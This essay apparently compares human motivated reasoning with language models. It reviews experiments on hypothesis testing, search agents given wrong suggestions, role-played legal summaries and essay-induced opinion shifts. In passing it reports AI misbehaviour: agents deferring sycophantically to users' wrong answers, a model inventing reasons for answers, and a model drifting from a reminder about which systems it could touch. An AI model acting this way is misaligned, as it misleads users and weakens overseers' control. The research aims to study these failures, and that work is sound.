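Say 10 people in a town of 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor's list of risk factors picks out 10 people, 6 of whom have it. If she examines someone on the list, she has a 4 in 10 chance of finding a healthy person, while if she examines someone not on it, she has a 4 in 990 chance of finding a case she missed. Examining someone on the list, which is a positive test, is therefore 99 times as likely to show that the list is wrong. Most things that people investigate are fairly rare, so positive testing is often a good habit, although people may keep using it where it doesn't work.

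Someone who tests an idea on cases where she expects it to succeed may be choosing the tests most likely to show that it is wrong, so this choice is not always an attempt to protect a belief.

### Language models guessing rules

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, had language models play Wason's game with sixteen different rules, such as "all odd", "descending" and "all prime numbers". Each game started with a set of numbers that fitted four of the rules. The model then guessed the rule, proposed a set of numbers to test, learned whether the set fitted the rule, and guessed again, for 45 rounds. It succeeded if it stated the right rule at any point.

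The results cover eleven models, counting three sizes of Qwen3 twice, once with long written reasoning before each move and once without. Each model played 80 games. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven made fewer incompatible tests than compatible ones. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests was 0.66 for Gemini and 0.14, or about one to seven, for the largest Qwen3 with reasoning. GPT-4o solved nine games, all with its first guess, so it never found the rule by testing.

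Long reasoning helped the Qwen3 models find more rules, but they tested their guesses less broadly:

| Model | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning | Ratio without reasoning | Ratio with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

With reasoning, these models wrote over a thousand tokens per move instead of about eight. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the gains didn't come from less confirmation bias. The models may have become better at thinking up rules or interpreting the answers, while still mostly proposing sets that fitted their latest guess.

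This fits poorly with another of their findings, that higher ratios were correlated with more success. The correlation held both among models with long reasoning and among those without it. But the comparison included runs in which the prompt encouraged broader testing, and it mixed weak models with strong ones. Gemini may test more widely and also be better at the game for other reasons.

Of the ten models for which we can compare solved and unsolved games played with the ordinary prompt, six tested more broadly in the games they solved, and four did not. Gemini's ratio was 0.85 in solved games, before it found the rule, and 0.56 in unsolved ones. QwQ-32B's ratios were 0.66 and 0.31. Qwen3 14B with reasoning had a lower ratio in solved games (0.13) than in unsolved ones (0.19), and the 8B version was similar. Some rules are also easier than others, so even the six may have succeeded for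 reasons unrelated to how they tested.

Klayman and Ha's objection applies here too. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge it but reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. Some of the rules are narrow, though. If the rule is "all prime numbers" and the starting set is 97-67-37, a model might guess "descending". It could refute that guess with the compatible test 9-6-3, which descends but isn't all primes, so a low ratio in such a game may reflect good play.

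The models may also have tested narrowly because they hadn't thought of any other rules. In one check, the researchers gave three Qwen3 models a list of the rules that fitted the starting numbers and told them that each was equally likely. The ratios were 0.55, 0.87 and 1.00, compared with 0.15, 0.19 and 0.14 in the main experiment. These games were much shorter, with only four tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, seeing the alternatives should make someone who hadn't thought of them much more willing to test her guess, but it shouldn't have such a large effect on someone who is attached to her guess.

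In a second game, models had to work out which objects turned on a machine and whether it needed all of them, any of them or exactly one. Models again mostly made fewer incompatible tests than compatible ones, but Qwen3 32B without reasoning made equal numbers of each. With reasoning, it made about half as many incompatible tests as compatible ones, and its success rate fell from 64% to 57%. The preference for compatible tests is therefore common, but it depends on the task and on how the model is run, and reasoning can strengthen it.

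### Search agents given a wrong answer

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built 1,000 small fictional worlds and let ten agents search them. Each world had 19 to 29 documents, each a sentence or two long, with invented names so that the agents couldn't rely on memory. The agents could run a keyword search, which returned up to three titles with snippets, and use a second tool to open a document in full.

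Two hundred of the worlds tested the effect of a wrong hypothesis. In one, the user asked who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. In some trials the user asked only that. In others the user added that they thought it was Maren Corvane but weren't sure, and wanted the agent to check. Three documents with later attributions supported Corvane, and three firsthand records from the time supported the true author, Dagny Vantiel, so an agent that read both kinds had reason to choose Vantiel. The agent could run a search or open a document up to eight times in total before it had to answer.

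Xiao and Yu left one of the ten agents, Claude Fable 5, out of this comparison because it often returned empty answers, and more often in one condition than in the other. For the other nine, the first three columns of figures below show the drop, in percentage points, that the user's wrong suggestion caused in the agent's accuracy, in how often it retrieved any document for the true author, and in how often it opened one. The last column shows how often the agent still gave the wrong author after opening such a document, first without the suggestion and then with it.

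| Agent | Accuracy lost | Retrieval lost | Opening lost | Wrong author after opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5% → 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% → 0% |
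| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1% → 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% → 0% |

The same suggestion lowered two agents' scores by over 40 points and did not detectably harm three others. The two agents that did worse went wrong at different stages.

When given the suggestion, the two GPT-5.6 agents mostly failed to find the opposing evidence. Luna retrieved it in about 21% of worlds with the suggestion, compared with 76% without. When Luna was given the suggestion and still retrieved the evidence, it always opened it, so there is no sign here that it avoided opening unwelcome evidence.

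Qwen3-Next looks more like that. After the user's suggestion, it still retrieved opposing evidence in 66% of worlds, but it opened a document in only 39% of those cases, compared with 77% when the user had suggested nothing. This result is the closest match to human studies of selective exposure. But an agent may also stop reading after it opens a document naming the user's candidate because it treats the check as complete. Stopping early would still be a fault in its research, but it wouldn't require an aversion to the unread documents.

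MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku usually opened the opposing evidence, but they still gave the user's answer more often than they did when the user suggested nothing. MiniMax gave the user's answer in 45% of the trials in which it had opened an opposing document. It may have judged that document too harshly, as Lord and colleagues' students did with studies they disagreed with. It may also have deferred to the user, or failed to recognize why a firsthand record is more reliable than a later one. It made the same mistake in 23% of trials without any suggestion, so the last explanation probably accounts for some of its errors.

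The division into stages is rough. Xiao and Yu assign an agent to the last group if its accuracy fell and neither retrieval nor opening fell by 20 points or more, so MiniMax is in that group even though it opened documents somewhat less often. The figures for what happened after opening exclude trials in which the agent opened nothing relevant, so the sets of worlds compared with and without the suggestion differ slightly. An agent might also have seen the opposing claim without opening anything, because the snippets could reveal a document's answer.

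### Repeating the user's words, or trusting the user

The largest losses may have come simply from the names in the models' searches. With a suggestion, the share of searches containing the wrong candidate's name rose from 14% to 79% for Luna and from 15% to 68% for Sol. The search tool ranked documents by matching words, so a search for "Maren Corvane" brought up documents about Maren Corvane. Each world had three documents supporting the wrong candidate, enough to fill a page of results.

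Searching for Corvane is a natural way to check whether Corvane wrote the tables. It is a positive test, and it might have worked well on a search engine that found documents by subject. Xiao and Yu say that they can't separate a preference for supporting evidence from repetition of the user's words. One way to separate them would be to have the user say that they doubt Corvane wrote the tables and ask the agent to check. The name would be just as prominent, but the user would favor the opposite answer. If the agent's searches were still equally one-sided, it would probably be repeating the user's words.

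The agents may also have trusted the user. When the user suggested the correct author, accuracy rose in all nine agents, by between 2 and 30.5 points. Luna gained most from a correct suggestion and lost most from a wrong one, as would be expected if it trusted users heavily, though sycophancy would produce the same results. Some trust is reasonable, as it was with the expert's hint in the multiple-choice experiments, because people who ask a question often know something about it. But these users said they weren't sure and asked for a check, so a good researcher would have given the documents more weight.

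Xiao and Yu tried to remove the user's influence by asking agents to state their own hypothesis before searching. This had a detectable effect on the accuracy of only one agent, GLM-5. The result doesn't show that agents give more weight to a user's hypothesis than to their own, because the two kinds of hypothesis also differed in content and in how often they were right. An agent has no evidence when it guesses who wrote a fictional book, and it can hardly name a candidate it has never encountered.

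### Bias without a hypothesis

Search results can push an agent towards a wrong answer even when nobody has suggested one. In a second experiment, Xiao and Yu showed agents the same three documents on the first page of results, but swapped the positions of the document supporting the right answer and the one supporting the wrong answer. Agents could search or open a document only three times in total. Putting the document supporting the wrong answer first made nine of the ten agents detectably more likely to give that answer, with increases ranging from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66 points for MiniMax.

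When the researchers put the full text of all the relevant documents in the prompt, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. This version also gave the models much more text, but having to choose what to read does seem to make agents more sensitive to what comes first. Claude Opus 5's results illustrate why. In the 200 trials where the wrong document came first, it opened the right one 58 times and never gave the wrong answer in those trials. In the other 142, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time.

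An agent with no preference can collect one-sided evidence because of the order of its search results. If an agent opened mostly one side's documents, a researcher needs to know which results it saw, and in what order, before attributing the pattern to a goal.

### Persisting after failed work

People are known to defend work they have already done, and a third experiment comes closer to that situation. People may persist with a failing project partly because they feel responsible for choosing it, and giving up would mean admitting a mistake. That would be a directional goal, with "I was right to start this" as the favoured conclusion.

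Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten searches that led to a dead end, then let them continue. For comparison, they gave the same agents an equally long record of irrelevant searches. They measured whether the agent ever switched to searches that led towards the answer. Eight of the nine agents switched less often after the dead end than after the irrelevant searches. For seven of them, the rate fell by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. The drop was much larger for the eighth, Qwen3-Next, which switched every time with no record, 87% of the time after irrelevant searches, and 23.5% of the time after the dead end.

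The researchers then described identical failed work either as the agent's own or as notes left by a previous assistant. No agent showed a detectable difference, and for eight of the ten the researchers could rule out an effect larger than five points in either direction. Qwen3-Next was, if anything, less likely to switch when the work was described as a previous assistant's. So the agents don't seem to have persisted to prove themselves right. A simpler explanation is that a long record of searches for one thing makes another search for it the most likely continuation.

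The test has limits, though. The agents hadn't done the earlier work and were only told in a line of text that they had. A person who read "here is the work you have done so far" about searches she didn't remember making might not feel very defensive about them either. Several agents also probably switched in nearly every trial under both descriptions, which would leave little room for a difference.

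### A hypothesis is not a wish

Wason's students, the models in the number game and the search agents all started with an idea of what the answer might be, but nobody gave them a reason to want that idea to be true. An agent that searches for Maren Corvane, for example, has no stake in who wrote the tables. Its search may be one-sided, and the results may mislead it, but these experiments don't show that a directional goal contributed to either problem.

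They do bear indirectly on Kunda's suggestion that a wish may do no more than prompt a slanted question. If a goal can prompt a model to ask such a question, Luna's searches show how one-sided evidence could follow. An agent working for Corvane's publisher might begin by asking whether Corvane wrote the tables, search for her name and find three documents that name her as the author. It would not need to avoid any evidence deliberately. But Xiao and Yu supplied the question themselves, so their experiment did not test whether a goal affects which question a model asks.

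To test whether a directional goal makes an agent search selectively, researchers would have to keep the suggested answer the same, or suggest none, and vary only which answer would benefit the agent's side. Both teams found that telling models to look for opposing evidence often helped, but this instruction may help less when a model has a goal that favours one result than when its search is merely careless.

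### Lawyers' summaries

In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) asked OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B to summarize 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal cases and half in private disputes. The models wrote as a judge, as a lawyer for one side or the other, or with no assigned role. For each ruling, other models listed the relevant facts, marked which favoured the defence (or, in private disputes, the plaintiff), and checked which of the listed facts each summary included.

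Models given a lawyer's role left more of the facts out of their summaries than models given a judge's role or no role, even though o1's summaries were much longer when it wrote as a lawyer. In criminal cases, o1 averaged 670 words as a defence lawyer and 380 as a judge. Three people with Swiss legal training rated summaries of ten rulings and saw the same pattern. They judged all of o1's defence summaries, but fewer than a fifth of its prosecution summaries, to be favourable to the defence.

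That sounds like a strong effect of the role on selection. The fact counts are much less dramatic. Cho and colleagues subtracted the share of unfavourable facts that a summary included from the share of favourable ones. A score of 0.05 would mean that it included favourable facts 5 percentage points more often. In criminal cases, two different models did the marking and checking:

| Role | Facts, GPT-4o | Facts, DeepSeek | Court's reasoning, GPT-4o | Court's reasoning, DeepSeek |
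|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence lawyer | 0.012 | 0.041 | −0.025 | −0.036 |
| Prosecutor | 0.001 | 0.019 | −0.093 | −0.105 |
| Judge | 0.026 | 0.030 | −0.071 | −0.097 |
| No role | 0.047 | 0.048 | −0.044 | −0.061 |

Models playing the defence lawyer chose facts that leaned towards the defence by only one or two points more than those chosen by models playing the prosecutor. The scores varied considerably between the combinations of models that Cho and colleagues averaged. The summaries written with no role leaned furthest towards the defence. If the defence lawyer role had made the models pick out helpful facts, its summaries should have scored higher than those with no role.

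The gap was clearer for the court's reasoning, at about seven points between defence and prosecution. In private disputes it was small, and the two evaluating models gave different results for which side's lawyer favoured the plaintiff more. The roles therefore changed how much of the ruling the models reported, and the defence role made them report relatively more of the court's arguments for the defence. But the evidence that they selected facts to suit their role is weak. The human raters may have been responding mainly to tone, since a summary that argues for the defendant and rebuts the other side will sound favourable whichever facts it includes. Their ratings also covered only five criminal rulings.

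The prompts make even the clearer results hard to interpret. The defence lawyer's instructions were to summarize the arguments supporting the client, give the facts behind those arguments, and refute likely objections. The judge's instructions were to be impartial and to summarize the facts first. A model that followed these instructions would leave out different things in each role even if its judgement were unbiased. The prosecutor's role also isn't simply the opposite of the defence lawyer's, because Swiss prosecutors have a legal duty to consider evidence on both sides, and the prompt included this duty.

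Cho and colleagues call the result motivated reasoning, a term that legal scholars also use for the partisanship expected of advocates. But the models were given the whole ruling, so they didn't have to search for evidence or decide who should win. A more revealing test would let a model open the case file one document at a time, tell it which side it works for, and ask for an honest estimate of that side's chances. If it opened different documents for the defence than for the prosecution, and its estimates differed accordingly, the role would have affected the evidence it gathered as well as what it reported.

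## Does asking for accuracy reduce the bias?

Giving people a stronger reason to be right often reduces the bias that a directional goal causes in their reasoning. But the effect depends on when they get that reason and what they do with it, and it can even make their judgements worse.

### Expecting to justify a judgement

Experimenters usually strengthen an accuracy goal by telling people that they will have to explain their judgement to someone. Kruglanski and Freund (1983) did this, and also tried telling people that their ratings would affect the life of the person they were rating. According to Kunda, these people showed a weaker primacy effect, which is the tendency to give more weight to what one learns first, and relied less on ethnic stereotypes when marking essays. In a simulated murder trial, Tetlock (1983) found that people who expected to justify their beliefs were also less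 swayed by the order of the evidence.

Tetlock (1985) tested whether people who have to defend a judgement just play safe and give milder answers. The study used another common bias, the tendency to explain what someone does by his character even when he had little choice. People who expected to justify themselves drew weaker conclusions about a person's character if he had had little choice, but not if he had acted freely. If they had only been playing safe, they would have drawn weaker conclusions in both cases.

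The warning worked only if people got it before they saw the evidence. When Tetlock gave it after the evidence but before people made their judgements, it had no effect. So an accuracy goal seems to change how people take in the evidence, and a person who has already read it one-sidedly may not be able to correct for that by trying to be fair at the end.

The effect of having to answer to others also depends on the audience. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, say that people criticize their own views in advance when they don't know what their audience thinks, but can aim to please the audience when they do. *Do the Right Thing* put advertising staff through a simulated meeting about an advertisement and found that having to answer to others sometimes led them to emphasize socially acceptable information over the most accurate information. In those cases, it had given them something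 closer to a directional goal.

Some biases persist even when people want to be accurate. One is hindsight bias, the belief that whatever happened was bound to happen. Kunda argues that wanting to be right helps only people who know a better way of reasoning, recognize that it is better, and can bring it to mind when they need it.

### When more thought makes things worse

Tetlock and Boettger looked for a task in which careful people would do worse than careless ones. They asked 160 students to predict the grade average of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also read irrelevant facts about him, for example that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and had never dated anyone for more than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of another group of students judged each of these facts useless for predicting grades.

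The researchers told participants to predict an average of 3.0 if they had no useful information, then measured how far their predictions were from 3.0. Among participants who expected their answers to stay confidential, the irrelevant facts reduced this distance from 0.58 to 0.32. Among those who expected an interview about their answers, it fell from 0.62 to 0.11, which means they had almost stopped using the one relevant fact. Tetlock and Boettger call this weakening of predictions by irrelevant facts the dilution effect.

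Their written thoughts help explain why. One student thought Robert's short relationships were a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided he was superficial because he was cheerful. These students had no reason to want Robert to do well or badly, but they worked hard to find meaning in everything they read.

When the additional facts were relevant (for example, that Robert enjoyed intellectual activities), students who expected an interview made more extreme predictions than the others (0.78 from the average, compared with 0.67), so caution doesn't explain the result. People usually assume that what they're told in conversation is relevant, so the students may have thought that the experimenters wouldn't mention tennis unless it mattered. But this explanation is less convincing because the experimenters had told them that the information might not be useful.

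According to Hall (2015), later research also found that accountability can either weaken or amplify cognitive biases.

### Wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer

In most of these experiments, people had no reason to prefer one answer. Kunda suspected that when people do prefer one, a stronger accuracy goal will often increase the bias. Someone who faces serious consequences for being wrong has more reason to think hard, and thinking hard can produce better justifications for what she already wants to believe. For example, the student who hopes she is good enough for a doctorate might examine her transcript more closely because several years of her life are at stake, and then find an ingenious explanation for the course she had to repeat.

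Earlier studies showed some signs that people can think more thoroughly and still be biased. Berscheid and colleagues (1976) had people watch a discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person and remembered more about them, but also liked them more. Howard-Pitney and colleagues (1986) gave people arguments for and against raising the drinking age. Those who cared more about the issue thought about the arguments more thoroughly, but a larger share of their thoughts about the opposing arguments were unfavourable. They also held more extreme views to begin with, which could explain the larger share. Neither study varied accuracy and directional goals separately, and Kunda wrote in 1990 that nobody had seriously tried to.

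Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, came closer. In four experiments with 1,114 people, participants said which of two kinds of pattern they had seen on a screen. One kind was harmless. The other came with a one-in-three chance of an electric shock or, in later experiments, of losing money. Their answers didn't affect that chance, so they had nothing to gain from seeing the wrong pattern except some relief from worry. The researchers measured wishful thinking as:

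accuracy on harmless patterns − accuracy on threatening patterns

They also varied the bonus for a correct answer, by a factor of up to 200. In the first three experiments, people with larger bonuses took longer and reported concentrating harder, but they were no more accurate and showed just as much wishful thinking. In the fourth, people could take as long as they liked to gather more information about the pattern. Larger bonuses then reduced wishful thinking, specifically among people who put in more effort and became more accurate.

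These results don't support Kunda's conjecture, but they aren't a very good test of it. Her explanation requires people to build an argument, and judging a pattern on a screen gives them little opportunity to do so. A debating experiment by Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) seems more relevant. As Engelmann and colleagues report it, rewards for accuracy had no detectable effect on how far debaters persuaded themselves of the side they argued for. In other studies Engelmann and colleagues describe, bonuses of up to $50 didn't correct football fans' excessive optimism about their team, but incentives did reduce bias in what people remembered.

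In the energy-law experiment by Bolsen and colleagues, people who had to justify their position on the law ignored their party's endorsement, which is evidence against the conjecture that an accuracy goal often makes a directional bias worse. The best guess from these studies is that an accuracy goal reduces the bias when effort can improve the evidence, and otherwise does little. The conjecture is plausible but still has little evidence behind it.

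### Considering the opposite

A more specific request can work better than a general appeal to be fair. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested both on people who judge a study more harshly when it contradicts their views. Telling them to be objective and unbiased made no difference. The bias disappeared when they were asked how they would have judged the same study if it had produced the opposite result. A second experiment looked at how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Considering the opposite again corrected more of the bias than an instruction to be fair.

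Other biases show the same pattern. Asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently reduces hindsight bias, but warning them about the bias doesn't. People also become less confident in an answer when they have to give reasons against it. Giving reasons for it doesn't change their confidence, presumably because they had already thought of those reasons.

This makes sense if, as Kunda suggests, people don't notice that they favour supporting evidence or see nothing wrong with it. Someone who already believes she is being fair has no reason to change anything when a researcher asks her to be fair, but a question about the opposite result gives her a specific task.

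However, this method may remove the effects of prior beliefs as well as wishes, so its success doesn't show that a wish caused the bias. A reader who doubts a policy may trust a supporting study less than an opposing one simply because she is following Bayes' rule. If a researcher asked her to imagine the opposite result, she might decide that she was being unfair and rate the studies more similarly, even though her first ratings were reasonable.

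### Telling a model to be accurate

For language models, an "accuracy goal" can mean an instruction to be accurate or impartial, a procedure that makes the model consider alternatives, or training that rewards correct answers. An instruction leaves the model to work out what accuracy requires, while a procedure gives it steps to follow. Training changes the model's weights, so its effects can last beyond a single prompt.

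There is little evidence that simply asking for accuracy is enough to reduce the bias. The political replications included prompts that asked for evenhandedness, but the models didn't show the human pattern of bias in the first place, so we can learn little from those results about whether such prompts would reduce it. In Xiao and Yu's experiment with fictional authors, a user's wrong suggestion made six of the nine agents less accurate even though the user had asked them to check it. Accuracy might have fallen further without that request, but the request clearly didn't protect the agents much.

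Instructions should come first for people, but it isn't clear that the same is true for models. Mythos 5 was much less likely to follow a reminder about which systems it could touch after a few more turns. If accuracy instructions weaken in the same way, one given at the start of a long task may have little influence by the end.

### Making a model test alternatives

In their number-guessing game, Jhaveri and colleagues tried two procedures from research on people. In the first, called Think-in-Opposites, the model picks a property of its last test and proposes numbers with the opposite property. After 2-4-6, for example, it might try descending numbers.

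In the second, called Dual-Goal, the model looks for two rules, one for number sets called DAX and one for all other sets, called MED. Suppose it guesses that DAX sets contain only even numbers. It can then test 1-3-5 as an example of MED, which also tests whether its DAX rule is too narrow. The model can keep looking for examples that fit its ideas, as people tend to do, and still find counterexamples.

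Jhaveri and colleagues say the procedures raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Their table shows that these averages are for the six models that reasoned at length before each move. The last three columns give the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests.

| Model | Success, ordinary prompt | Success, opposites | Success, two rules | Ratio, ordinary prompt | Ratio, opposites | Ratio, two rules |
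|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 21% | 36% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 14B | 34% | 48% | 58% | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 32B | 41% | 61% | 60% | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 35% | 46% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 59% | 58% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The five models without long reasoning averaged 19% with the ordinary prompt, 25% with opposites and 13% with two rules. Kunda's conditions may explain the difference. A prompt can remind a model of a better method, but the model must also be able to use it, and it is hard to keep track of two rules without writing anything down.

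Broader testing doesn't fully explain the improvement. QwQ solved about seven more of its 80 games with the opposites prompt, although its ratio barely changed. Some models also wrote more with the new prompts. Qwen3 8B went from about 1,100 tokens per move to 1,700 with the opposites prompt and 2,100 with the two-rules prompt, so part of its improvement might come from extra reasoning. But QwQ improved with the opposites prompt while writing less.

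Proposing a test that could refute a guess is useful only if the model then draws the right conclusion from the result. In the second game, models had to work out which objects turned on a machine. Thinking in opposites raised Qwen3 32B's success from 57% to 86% when it reasoned at length. Without long reasoning, the same model also made more incompatible tests, but its success fell from 64% to 56%.

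### Reading more of the other side

Xiao and Yu found the same problem with search agents. They gave six agents a wrong suggestion from the user, and in some trials added one of two instructions. One told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis, and the other told it to open at least one source supporting each candidate it had seen. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often agents opened a document supporting the true author and how often they answered correctly.

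| Agent | Opening, search against | Accuracy, search against | Opening, both sides | Accuracy, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

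The wrong suggestion had mostly stopped the two GPT-5.6 agents from finding the opposing documents. Searching for contrary evidence helped because they then found many of those documents. Telling them to read both sides helped less, perhaps because an agent that has seen only one candidate can follow that instruction without looking for another.

GLM-5 was already opening the opposing documents, so the instruction must have changed how it used them. The instruction raised its score by about 30 points, while the wrong suggestion had lowered it by only about 21, so the instruction probably did more than cancel the suggestion. Even without a suggestion, GLM-5 declined to choose an author in about a fifth of trials, so the instruction may have led it to choose one more often.

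MiniMax opened more of the opposing documents and became less accurate. One possible reason is that an agent that has settled on the true author will, if it follows the instruction, look for evidence against the truth, which these worlds always contained. MiniMax had also often chosen the wrong author after reading a firsthand record, so more reading may just have given it more material to misjudge. Tetlock and Boettger's students similarly used more information without getting better at telling which of it mattered.

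Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory, and they tried the instructions only when the user was wrong. An instruction that made agents reject whatever the user suggested would have appeared to work very well. To rule this out, they would need to give the same instructions when the user suggests the right author, and check that the agents still choose that author.

### Training a better habit

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to make the better testing habit permanent. They recorded models playing the number game with the opposites prompt, then trained models to produce the same tests given only the ordinary prompt. The 1,600 recorded games provided 72,000 examples, including moves from games the model had failed to solve. Because the training rewarded imitation rather than correct answers, it taught a procedure more than a goal of being right.

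Training on recorded moves worked well on new rules in the same game. Models trained on their own moves did about as well as they had with the opposites prompt. The 8B model did best when trained on the 32B model's moves, which almost tripled its success rate. The training also helped somewhat in the game with objects, but less than the opposites prompt did.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tested the models on competition mathematics, telling a model whenever its answer was wrong and letting it try again up to five times. The trained 8B model eventually solved 60% of the problems from one competition and 40% of a second set, compared with 33% and 30% for the untrained version. The 32B model improved by only 7 and 2 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers interpret the 8B result as better self-correction, but a model that varies its answers more will also do better when it gets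 six attempts and is reliably told which ones are wrong. They never told a model that a correct answer was wrong, so the test doesn't show whether the trained model had become better at recognizing its own mistakes.

Rewarding correct answers is closer to giving a model an accuracy goal, but it does not necessarily remove a directional bias. Suppose users' suggestions are right on 80% of training questions, and the model is right on 70% when it works alone. A model that always agrees with the user will earn more reward than one that always ignores the user. The best policy would be to weigh the suggestion against its own reasoning, but the model might learn to always agree before it learns to do this. A reward for correctness could therefore produce sycophancy, and the model would give less accurate answers to users who are wrong more often than those in training.

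Rewarding a model only for its final answer also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one, such as the illogical steps in some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct Putnam solutions. Anthropic's extra training for Mythos 5, in contrast, included impossible tasks, on which the model gained nothing by convincing itself to continue.

### Does longer reasoning help?

A longer chain of thought is the closest a model comes to making more effort, so Kunda's worry about effort applies to models too. Longer reasoning nearly removed o4-mini's bias in So's small follow-up, but it led Claude 3.7 Sonnet to invent reasons for some answers it had previously declined to give.

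The pattern in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments might explain the difference. The documents o4-mini read contained figures it could recheck, such as one shift's share of near misses. Claude often lacked the facts it needed, and more reasoning couldn't supply them. On this view, longer reasoning helps when a model can use it to learn more from the evidence, but otherwise mainly lets it argue more.

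The results from Jhaveri and colleagues' game with objects don't fit this pattern neatly. The game rewards careful work, and long reasoning raised Qwen3 8B's success rate from 11% to 32%. But Llama 3.3 70B solved 78% of the games without long reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 70B, a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason at length, solved 41%. Its ratio of incompatible to compatible tests was also about half of Llama's. The two models differ in both training and how much they write, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the difference in results.

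## Which experiments would tell a real analogue from a resemblance?

We can explain many of the human-like results in language models without assuming that the model has a goal. For example, Claude overrated a football team when a prompt told it to play a devoted fan, so the instruction could explain the result. Before concluding that a model has a functional analogue of motivated reasoning, a researcher has to rule out at least five other explanations.

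A language model may slant its answer because it is following the prompt and giving the answer the user seems to want. It may be making a rational inference, because the sentence that assigns a goal often also contains information about the world. It may be continuing the tone of earlier text, as networks that predict each word from the words before it tend to do. If its training data described the experiment, it may be reproducing the published result. Or it may be imitating a character and writing what a person in that position would say.

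| Rival explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the prompt | The lean disappears when a slanted answer can't help anyone | The lean survives in a private estimate that nobody on the assigned side will see |
| Rational inference | The lean depends on how much the prompt reveals about the facts | A goal assigned by coin toss still produces a lean |
| Carry-over | Text with the same tone produces the same lean, whoever wrote it and whatever the goal | The same text produces opposite leans under opposite goals |
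| Recall of published studies | The model matches famous findings, including ones that later fail to replicate | The lean appears with unfamiliar material and an unfamiliar procedure |
| Imitation of a character | The lean matches what the model expects of the character in the prompt | The model predicts that the character would be fair, but is biased itself |

Some researchers would question whether imitation belongs on this list. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, suggest that people also act by completing patterns, roughly by asking what someone like them does in a situation like this. If so, a voter who defends her party is doing much the same as a model that plays a voter. An experiment could still separate the two cases. A model imitating a smoker should drop the smoker's doubts about cancer research as soon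 as the prompt tells it to play a non-smoker, whereas a real smoker can't drop hers on request.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Several of these explanations came up in a dispute over GPT-4o. Psychologists have long reported that people who write an essay against their own view shift their opinion towards what they wrote, and shift it further if they think they chose to write it. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance. Someone whose boss ordered the essay can blame the boss, but someone who volunteered has to reconcile the essay with her opinions. She then has a directional goal, because she wants to conclude that she meant what she wrote.

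Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried this on GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*. In the first study, the model wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution. The researchers then said they were moving on to an unrelated task and asked the model to ignore the essay and rate Putin from its broad knowledge. It answered four questions on seven-point scales, including one about his overall leadership. It rated him much higher after writing favourable essays than after writing hostile ones (d = 3.8), a very large effect by the standards of research on people.

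Their second study, with 150 essays per condition, tested the effect of choice. Some prompts ordered the model to write a particular essay. Others told it that it could choose freely, but added that the researchers already had more essays of one kind and would find the other kind more useful. Psychologists often use the same nudge on people. The table gives GPT-4o's average rating of Putin in standard deviations from the overall mean:

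| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Offering a choice widened the gap between favourable and hostile essays from 1.76 to 2.32, so about three quarters of the larger gap was present without a choice.

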